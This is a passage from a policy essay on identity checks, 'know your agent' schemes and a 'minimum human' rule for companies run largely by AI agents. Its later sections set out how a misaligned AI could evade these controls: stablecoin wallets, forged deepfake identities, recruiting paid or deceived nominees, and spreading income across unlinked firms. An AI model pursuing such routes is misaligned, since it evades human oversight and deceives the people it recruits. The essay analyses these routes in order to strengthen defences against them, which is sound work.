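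| 3. Open a bank account | Doubts about the owners, or the bank's own procedures | Often a confirmation, sometimes a live check | The bank can restrict or close the account | Gate, with occasional re-checks | 10 / 0 |
| 4. Accept card payments | A change of owner, signs of fraud or too many disputes | Records, and sometimes a live check | The processor can hold money or end the account | Lasting duty | 5 / 0 |
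| 5. List in an app store | Suspected fraud | Usually documents | The store can close the account | Gate, sometimes with a yearly fee | 5 / 0 |
| 6. List on a marketplace | A yearly reminder, or suspicion | A click each year, and a live check on suspicion | Sales stop after two 10-day deadlines | Lasting duty that software can usually meet | 15 / 0 |
| 7. Trade | Nothing | Software is enough | Customers complain | Neither | 0 / 0 |
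| 8. File taxes | Every year | A signature, often a PIN | Penalties, then forced collection | Lasting duty | 30 / 30 |
| 9. Keep records current | A new responsible party | A form | Usually nothing soon | Lasting duty, weakly enforced | 0 / 0 |
| 10. Answer a dispute | Each complaint | Software is enough for a chargeback | The company loses | Lasting duty that software can usually meet | 0 / 0 |
| **Total** | | | | | **75 / 30** |

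On these assumptions, the business needs about 75 minutes of its owner's time in the first year and 30 minutes in each later year. All of the later time goes to the tax return, because she must declare that she has examined it. If she signs after five minutes without reading it properly, the totals fall to 50 minutes in the first year and 5 in each later year, and the IRS can't tell from her signature how carefully she read it.

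Suppose the marketplace conducts a review and asks for a video call, and she spends 45 minutes finding the documents and attending the call. She then spends 75 minutes in a later year instead of 30, and she has to be available at short notice.

Reviews may also be hard to avoid for long. If each of the company's four accounts had a 10% chance of a live review each year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one review would be 34% in a year and 88% over five years. The 10% is invented, since the providers don't generally publish their rates, but even a modest rate would make it risky for the owner to be permanently absent.

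### When the person behind the name is gone

An owner can pass every check honestly in January 2027 and then lose interest in the business. Her AI agent answers the customers, pays the fees and clicks through the marketplace's yearly certification. If the taxes get paid, none of these institutions has much reason to look for her. They may first notice her absence when she misses a video call.

If she sells the company instead, the IRS and Stripe both depend on somebody reporting the sale. If the buyer just takes over the passwords, the first warning may come from the tax system, because Stripe might keep reporting the company's revenue under her tax number. If she sold in February 2027, that report might not reach the IRS until March 2028. Her wish to avoid tax on the buyer's income is probably a better safeguard here than any identity check.

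Lending an account is harder to detect, because the named person is still available. A processor might notice that a software company has started selling sneakers, and a marketplace might notice logins from another country. But if either asks for a selfie, the owner can take one and hand the account back to the borrower, so the selfie doesn't show that she runs the business.

Suppose she dies in May 2027. Her estate's representative can take over the company, but Delaware has no routine check that would reveal her death. The bank may hear from her family or find her in official death records. If it doesn't, software could run the company, provided it stayed solvent, with her still named as owner for the eleven months until the tax return is due in April 2028. That return is the next scheduled step that requires her, and the IRS may have recorded her death by then.

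### Re-checks at banks

A fixed timetable for re-checks would catch some of these changes, but US banks have no federal timetable for asking who owns a company. Compliance Alliance's *Grand Opening, Grand Closing* explains that in 2016 FinCEN declined to require updates at fixed intervals and instead relied on banks asking each time a company opened a new account. Under FinCEN's February 2026 order, banks no longer have to ask each time a company they already know opens another account.

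Banks must still monitor transactions and update customer information according to risk, so they now re-check mainly when something looks wrong. A customer can still satisfy a routine re-check by confirming the old details, but if the customer can't confirm them, FinCEN requires the bank to identify the owners again.

From July 2027, Article 26 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1624* (2024) will require banks to update information on higher-risk customers at least once a year and on all others at least every five years. A draft standard for low-risk customers, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 23 Customer identification data updates in low-risk situations*, keeps the five-year limit even if nothing has changed and no suspicious activity has appeared.

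Five years between updates is a long time for a small online business. If ownership changes at a random moment and nothing else reveals it, the change goes unnoticed for two and a half years on average, compared with six months under a yearly cycle. The article requires current "documents, data or information" but no meeting with the owner, so an AI agent could probably supply much of the update.

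Banks can look for changes in a customer's behavior between updates to the customer's information. Finansinspektionen, Sweden's financial regulator, divides monitoring into checking that this information is still current and checking that the customer's transactions match what the bank expects. The EU's new anti-money-laundering authority combines the same two approaches in its draft guidelines, according to CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*.

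Monitoring works less well when a business is uneventful. Vestlane (2026) raises this problem for private funds, where a customer relationship can last ten years and include long periods without observable activity. The example company makes frequent sales but has a similar problem, because 1,000 sales a month of the same $20 tool look normal whether the owner, someone who has bought the company or an AI agent is in charge.

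### Knowing the agent as well as the customer

Under *know your agent* (KYA) proposals, banks and merchants would also identify the software and monitor what it does. Ayers (2026), in *AI agents could be worth $236 billion by 2034*, lists four parts of such a scheme:

- establishing who and what the agent is
- confirming what it may do, and for whom
- keeping someone accountable for every action it takes
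- monitoring it continuously to make sure it stays within its limits

Ayers runs Socure, which sells identity checks, and the World Economic Forum published the article as his personal view. He concedes that even the strongest KYA scheme "collapses" without reliable checks on the person or organization behind the agent.

*How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments* (Davidovic and Tourpe, 2026), a staff note from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), suggests that regulators consider the implications of moving from "know your customer" (KYC) to "know your agent" (KYA). Under KYA, financial bots would need verifiable identities "linked to legal entities".

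Some companies have made this suggestion sound much firmer. *Who Banks the Agents?*, a paper from Anchorage Digital, whose bank offers services for agents, claims that the IMF called for the shift "outright" and treats this as independent support for the Forum's framework. But Davidovic and Tourpe explicitly avoid prescribing policy, and they took the suggestion from Ayers's article, so much of the apparent agreement goes back to one essay by an identity vendor.

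The link to a "legal entity" is also weaker than it may look, because the entity can be an LLC whose owner has stopped paying attention. GLEIF, the foundation behind a global system of company identifiers, describes one such link in detail in *Agentic AI in Payments* (2026). An agent could use a digital credential to prove which company it acts for and what it is allowed to do. The credential would expire after a set time, and the company could revoke it immediately.

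This would help other businesses. If the agent's credential showed a $500 limit, a hosting firm would know not to accept its signature on a $6,000 contract. The credential would do less to show that a human was still supervising the agent. GLEIF expects agents to work in groups, often briefly, so companies may need to issue and revoke credentials "on the fly". At that pace, software would probably do most of the issuing. Incode's *What the IMF Got Right About Know Your Agent* objects that the standards the IMF note discusses verify the agent and its mandate but not the human behind the action. Incode also sells identity checks, but its objection is good.

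The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consulting firm Capgemini, comes closest to describing continuing accountability. It recommends that each use of an agent have a written authorization naming the person who owns the deployment and the person who accepts the risk. The authorization also sets a schedule of reviews and lists changes that require fresh approval, such as giving the agent new tools. Somebody on call must be able to pause the agent and cut off its access.

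A large company could divide these roles among people who check one another, but in the example company one woman would hold them all. She would also authorize her own agent. Nobody else would know if she stopped doing the reviews unless a bank or another outsider asked to see them.

These schemes are still at an early stage. Some payment platforms admit only registered agents, according to Freshfields (2026), but PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* reports that the infrastructure for verifying agents does not yet exist at scale. Clifford Chance (2026) counts four major standards for agent payments that emerged within one year.

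A scheme could meet all three tests if the agent's permission to trade lapsed every 90 days unless its owner passed a live check. Four five-minute checks a year would raise the time required of her in a later year from 30 minutes to 50. If she died, the agent would have to stop within about 90 days instead of perhaps eleven months. But the scheme would not detect an owner who had lent her account to someone else. A borrower who paid her $50 to take the selfie for each check could keep the business running for $200 a year.

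### What repeated checks cost

More checks mean more copies of people's faces and identity documents. If the bank, processor, app store and marketplace each checked the owner every 90 days, she would take 16 selfies a year. A shared credential would reduce the copying, but whoever ran it might see much of her business, and one mistake could cut her off from all four accounts.

Monitoring payments raises a separate privacy problem, because payments can reveal a company's suppliers and prices. GLEIF describes cryptographic methods that could let an agent prove that a payment is within its limit without revealing the limit. This would protect trade secrets, but the owner would still have to identify herself just as often.

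Frequent checks would also exclude some legitimate owners. According to Springlex, the draft EU standard recognizes that refugees, asylum seekers and homeless people may have good reasons for lacking ordinary identity documents. Someone who struggled through one check with a sympathetic bank employee might fail an automated one three months later, and an owner in the hospital could miss it. Even if each check wrongly rejected only 1% of honest owners, checking 10,000 of them four times a year would produce about 400 wrongful rejections. Any such scheme would need a grace period and a human to correct mistakes, making it slower and more expensive.

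Monitoring can also produce more alerts than anyone can examine. Suppose 20 of 10,000 businesses have an absent owner. A system that flags 18 of them, along with 2% of the other businesses, produces about 218 alerts, of which only one in 12 is correct. After a few dozen false alarms, a reviewer may start closing alerts without checking them. The World Economic Forum warns that human checkpoints can turn into routine approvals as volumes grow. It recommends focusing human review on the most consequential actions, rotating reviewers, and testing them with cases whose correct answer is known.

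A one-person company has no other reviewer to rotate in. If the bank emails the owner to ask whether she is still in charge, the AI agent that reads her inbox may reply in her place.

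## Would these requirements stop a misaligned AI?

An owner who lets her agent answer the bank's emails is still there if somebody looks for her. A misaligned AI might have no honest human behind it at all. There is a reassuring argument that such a system could not get far in business:

1. Every route to real income passes a step that needs a natural person.
2. An AI cannot meet that step itself.
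3. No person will meet it for the AI.
4. If somebody does, the authorities or the companies involved can find the business and stop it.

If the first three claims are all true, the AI earns nothing. If any of them is false, the argument depends entirely on the fourth, which must then hold for forged identities and crypto income as well as human helpers.

The requirements can be worth having even if the claims aren't perfectly true, because it matters how much an AI could earn. If one advanced AI chip rents for $2.50 an hour, the example company's $240,000 a year in software sales would pay for about 11 chips running around the clock, before any other costs. A tenth of those sales would pay for one, and a large model usually needs several chips to run.

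### Small sales and stablecoins

A business can avoid some marketplace checks and tax reports by keeping its sales below the thresholds that trigger them. But this hardly helps a seller who accepts card payments, because the payment processor asks for a person's details at sign-up.

Stablecoins are a more serious problem for the claim that every route needs a person. Someone who keeps them in a self-held wallet controls the keys alone. When one such wallet pays another, no bank, exchange or other firm with a legal duty to identify customers takes part. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets anti-money-laundering standards, treats these payments as a key vulnerability. According to FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026), more than 250 stablecoins were in circulation by mid-2025, worth over $300 billion in total.

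*AI Agents Can Already Pay in Crypto* (Daodu, 2026) reports 13 million payments by AI agents on a single blockchain, the XRP Ledger. The count doesn't show how much money changed hands or how many of the agents were working for a person, though presumably nearly all were.

Read literally, then, the claim is false. An AI could sell software for stablecoins without showing anyone an identity document.

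The usual reply is that the AI would face checks again when it tried to grow or spend the money. Most people who want a $20 tool expect to pay by card. An exchange that turns stablecoins into dollars has to identify its customer. Large companies have also begun to block agents they can't identify. Amazon blocked Meta's shopping agent, and Daodu reports that JPMorgan Chase has barred outside agents from its customers' accounts. Proof, an identity company in Boston, has introduced a protocol that lets a website require evidence that an agent acts for someone whose government ID and biometrics Proof has checked. If many sellers adopted something similar, an AI would still need a person to spend its money.

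This reply works better against human criminals than against an AI. A human thief eventually wants a house or a car, and usually needs ordinary money to buy one. An AI would mostly buy computing and online services, and it might be able to pay for some of those directly with stablecoins. FATF knows of cases in which criminals bought prohibited goods without first converting their stablecoins, but has little data on how common this is. How well the reply works against an AI therefore depends a lot on how many computing suppliers accept stablecoins without asking who is paying, and there seems to be no good figure for that.

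Stablecoins are also risky for the AI because their issuers may be able to freeze them. Some countries require issuers to build in this ability, which can work even on coins in a self-held wallet. Someone has to identify the wallet as suspicious first, but investigators are already looking for such wallets. AML Intelligence (2026) reports FATF's finding that most identified illicit blockchain activity now involves stablecoins.

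The claim holds fairly well for a business the size of the example company, which depends on card payments and an app store. It fails for a small business whose customers and suppliers both use crypto.

### Forged identities

An AI is not a natural person, so it cannot honestly pass a check that requires one, but it could pass with a convincing forgery. In an earlier Tax Justice Network article, *When AI runs a company, who is the beneficial owner* (2025), Knobel regards a person who hides behind an AI-made identity as much like one who hides behind a nominee. The difference is that a company register or bank would have to detect that the nominee doesn't exist.

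Criminals have already got past some banks' identity checks. In an alert to financial institutions, FinCEN (2024) described an increase since 2023 in reports of suspected *deepfakes*, which are realistic images, audio or video made with AI. Some criminals had opened accounts with identities that the banks suspected were AI-made, and had used the accounts to receive and launder money from other frauds. The alert gives no totals, and the banks' suspicions don't prove that the identities were AI-made.

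FinCEN also found that banks often caught the forgeries when they reviewed the account-opening documents again. In other cases, odd account activity led the bank to look more closely. A forgery that works at sign-up may therefore fail months later. This is another reason for re-checks, which US banks now have fewer routine occasions to make. FinCEN also recommends live audio or video checks, though it accepts that some impostors may be able to respond to them.

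The US Department of Homeland Security has tested remote identity checks. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one of seven products for checking identity documents met the department's goal for rejecting fakes. Products that compare a selfie with a photograph did better, and 10 of 16 met at least the department's minimum standard. A government laboratory helped supply the fakes, which may have been better or worse than the ones banks usually see. A bank can also combine several checks, so a forger who gets past a weak document reader may still fail another check.

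The FBI's *2025 IC3 Report* (2026), from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, has the newest official figures on AI and fraud. It counts 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. About 71% of that money went to investment scams. Only 460 of the complaints were about identity theft, with losses of $1.6 million. These figures don't measure whether the requirements would stop a misaligned AI.

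AI-made identities may be more common than these figures suggest. The figures count only the AI that victims noticed, and they count people who lost money, not accounts opened under a false name. If a bank accepts a customer who doesn't exist, there is no identity theft victim to complain to the FBI. The figures also don't separate people using AI as a tool from an AI acting alone, and there is no sign that any of these cases involved the latter.

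FATF's *Artificial Intelligence and Deepfakes*, published in December 2025, describes criminals in one country who merged victims' details with their own to open bank accounts. Officials elsewhere called the situation a "technological arms race". Both the forgeries and the detectors are improving, so nobody can predict how often a forged identity would succeed next year. Relying on remote checks alone to keep an AI out would be unwise.

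### People who would lend a name

An AI doesn't need to fake an identity if it can find a real person to act for it. That person has a genuine passport and a real face, and can come back for a second video call. They might be a willing backer, a paid nominee or someone the AI has deceived.

A willing backer may do nothing wrong at first. The founders in the agent demonstrations took selfies for their software and were open about it, and an owner could do the same for an AI whose goals she had misjudged. She might also like the income and stop asking where it comes from. Knobel lists this as a separate case, in which a person or company sets up a business and then leaves all decisions to AI.

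Plenty of evidence shows that people lend their names for money. A *money mule* lets criminals pass stolen money through his or her bank account. In 2023, police forces working with Europol, the EU's police agency, identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters, or about 23 mules for each recruiter, and made 1,013 arrests. The true numbers are certainly higher, because the operation counted only the people it found.

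North Korea's remote workers are perhaps the closest human parallel to an AI in this position. They are skilled at computer work but cannot lawfully take jobs at American companies, so they need other people's identities to earn money from them. The FBI reports that the North Korean government has sent thousands of these workers around the world to get hired under false pretenses and raise money for its weapons program. A United Nations panel estimated in 2024 that the workers earned between $250 million and $600 million a year.

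Americans helped them. According to the US Justice Department, Christina Chapman of Arizona took part in a scheme that placed workers at more than 300 US companies and brought in over $17 million. A court sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. That November, three other Americans pleaded guilty to letting workers abroad use their identities. One, a soldier at the time, received at least $51,397, and the other two received at least $4,500 and $3,450. These payments total less than 5% of the roughly $1.28 million that employers paid in salaries, so a usable American identity was fairly cheap.

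Other helpers don't know what they are part of. In March 2025 a homebuyer in Missouri wired more than $1.3 million to an account that a fraudster had named in an email. The FBI found that the account's owner was also a victim. A scammer had told the owner to send $1 million on to Hong Kong. Of the 3,780 people whom a separate FBI program warned about cryptocurrency investment fraud in 2025, 78% had not realized they were being scammed.

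An AI could plausibly recruit people in the same ways, since mules and remote workers' helpers often deal with someone they know only through messages. FATF includes a scenario in which AI agents recruit and manage account holders for a money launderer. It notes that several of its scenarios draw on real cases but doesn't identify which, so this one doesn't establish that AI agents have done this. In the known schemes, though, people planned the operation and decided whom to trust. No public case shows an AI recruiting a nominee for its own purposes.

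Even so, the claim that no person will help looks like the weakest of the four, because a single exception would make it false. Suppose only one person in 10,000 would accept such an offer. If the AI approached 50,000 people, it could expect about five to accept, and the chance that everyone would refuse is below 1%. Some of those who refused might report the offer, which is a real risk to the AI, but most people delete messages like that.

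Better technology doesn't fix this weakness either, because even a perfect camera check would accept a nominee with genuine papers. The human schemes show that people regularly lend their names for small sums.

### Finding the business and stopping it

The last defense is to catch the business after it starts. The FBI has had some success doing this with stolen money. In 2025 it asked banks to freeze funds in 3,900 cases involving $1.16 billion, and they froze $679 million (58%).

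An AI's business would probably be harder to catch than that figure suggests. The FBI acted in cases that somebody had reported, usually a victim who knew where the money had gone. Those cases covered about 6% of the $20.9 billion in losses reported to the FBI that year, a total given in SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026). An AI that sold a decent $20 tool and refunded unhappy customers might have no victims, so nobody would have a reason to report it.

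Detection can also be slow. Chapman's scheme ran for about three years before agents searched her home in October 2023. In three years, the example company would take in $720,000 from software. Many employers deceived by such schemes never noticed or never complained. The FBI identified only "dozens" of victim companies through complaints to its center in 2025, although Chapman's case alone had involved more than 300 in earlier years.

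Banks are also badly placed to see a whole scheme. FinCEN recently studied more than 33,000 reports of suspected cryptocurrency investment scams from about 1,300 financial institutions. Greig (2026), in *Treasury urges banks to file cyber scam reports*, explains that each institution typically saw only one phase of a scam. One bank might see a customer's savings leave and another might see money arrive in a new account, and neither transfer has to look strange by itself.

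Borders slow enforcement further. The FBI works with India's police against call centers that defraud Americans, and 13 joint operations in 2025 led to about 175 arrests. But Americans and others filed more than 80,000 complaints about this kind of fraud in the same year, reporting losses of over $2.9 billion. In one case, police raided a network near Delhi only after victims had reported losing $48.7 million to it. The US and Indian governments both want to cooperate on these cases, and some other governments would not.

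An AI could also run many small firms instead of one large one. Whether this protects it depends on whether investigators can get from one firm to the next. Suppose that investigators have a 5% chance of finding any given firm in a year, and compare one firm that earns $240,000 with twenty that earn $12,000 each:

| Arrangement | Average income lost in a year | Chance of losing everything |
|---|---|---|
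| One firm | $12,000 | 5% |
| Twenty firms with no connection between them | $12,000 | Practically zero |
| Twenty firms, where finding one exposes the rest | About $154,000 | 64% |

With no links between them, the extra firms work like insurance. With links, each one is another chance to get caught.

Real investigations suggest that links are common. In April 2025 a city government in Oregon sent over $6 million to the same fraudulent account that had received the Missouri homebuyer's money a month earlier. Because the FBI had already flagged the account, the receiving bank questioned the transfer and the city's bank recalled the money. FATF describes a bank that asked a suspicious company for photographs of its premises. Software found that the background of the photographs closely resembled a counterfeit document from an earlier high-risk customer. The card industry's list of terminated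 merchants similarly connects companies through their owners.

Each person an AI recruits is also a witness who could help investigators. The account owner in the Missouri case had been told to send money to Hong Kong, and once the FBI learned this, it could ask for a freeze there too. A nominee facing prison has a strong reason to hand over messages and payment records. She may not know she was working for an AI, but investigators could still learn which accounts she opened and who paid her. The more people an AI needs, the greater the chance that one of them might talk, get bored or ask for more money.

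Shutting down a business doesn't necessarily stop the AI running it. Closing the accounts takes away the AI's income and perhaps its rented computers, but if the software is still running somewhere, it can try again with another person. The threat of prison can still deter human helpers, though not the AI itself, because the helpers would face the same charges whether they worked for a person or a program.

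So investigators would probably find a business that cheated people or grew quickly, though perhaps only after a year or more. A small, honest-looking one might last much longer. The known cases don't show how much longer, because they include only the schemes that investigators found.

### A "minimum human" for every company

Knobel proposes to close some of these gaps by requiring at least one verified human in every company, whom the law could hold liable. He calls this person the "minimum" human. His article in ACAMS Today sets out the main parts of the idea:

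- The person proves that they are human by appearing in person, for example at a police station or a bank.
- The check happens when the company is formed and again whenever its ownership changes, so that an AI can't simply buy an existing company.
- The person is liable if no other human is involved, or if the only other human gave the AI a vague or unrelated instruction.
- Countries could also require the person to live there, or have a licensed professional confirm that the person exists.

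He would suspend remote company formation until officials can reliably tell real video from fake. He would also apply the human requirement to anyone who runs a business, including sellers on online platforms, even if they have no company.

The proposal looks strong against forged identities because a deepfake can't appear in person at a police station. The proposal would also rule out the zero-member company and the pair of companies that own each other, since either arrangement would need a living person. It would be a large change for Delaware, which currently forms companies without checking anyone's identity.

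The proposal does much less about people who lend their names. A paid nominee can visit a police station as easily as she can take a selfie. Liability should raise the price she charges. A residence rule would keep her within reach of the courts, but that didn't deter the three Americans who lent their identities to remote workers, two of them for less than $5,000 each. The proposal also doesn't require regular re-checks, so nobody would notice that an owner had lost interest or died until the company changed hands.

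In the Tax Justice Network article, Knobel also argues that the definition of a beneficial owner should include anyone who benefits financially from a company, even without owning or controlling it. Colombia already counts benefits such as the right to dividends. Registers would then need to collect information on bank accounts and payments as well as passports. The change could expose a backer who takes the profits but denies being in charge. It would fail in the case that worries AI safety researchers most, where the AI spends everything it earns on computing and pays no dividends.

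The obvious objection is cost. Knobel replies that the burden would not be excessive for someone who lives in the country, because they could visit an ordinary local office. That is probably true for one founder, but the total could be large. Suppose a country forms a million companies a year, and each visit takes two hours of a founder's time, worth $30 an hour, plus $40 worth of an official's time. The visits would cost $100 million a year. If 100 of those companies would otherwise have had an AI with a forged identity behind them, stopping each one would cost $1 million. Whether that is worth the money depends on what the AI would have done, and nobody knows whether the requirement would stop 100 such companies or none.

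Requiring an in-person check would also exclude some people. It would end the online company formation that Estonia and other EU countries now offer, and founders who live far from an office or have a disability would find it harder than an online check. A residence rule would encourage a trade in nominee directors like Singapore's, which would give an AI more people to hire.

Remote checks also exclude people. In the Homeland Security test, four of the seven document products failed the minimum standard for accepting genuine documents, and Biometric Update reports that one rejected more than 97% of them. An official at a counter can look at an unusual document and ask about it.

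That conversation might be the most useful part of the proposal. A person tricked into fronting a company may never have had to explain it to anyone. If an official asked her what the company does, who suggested it, and whether she understood that she would be liable for its debts, she might realize that something was wrong. A paid nominee could rehearse the answers, but she could not later claim that nobody had told her what she was agreeing to.
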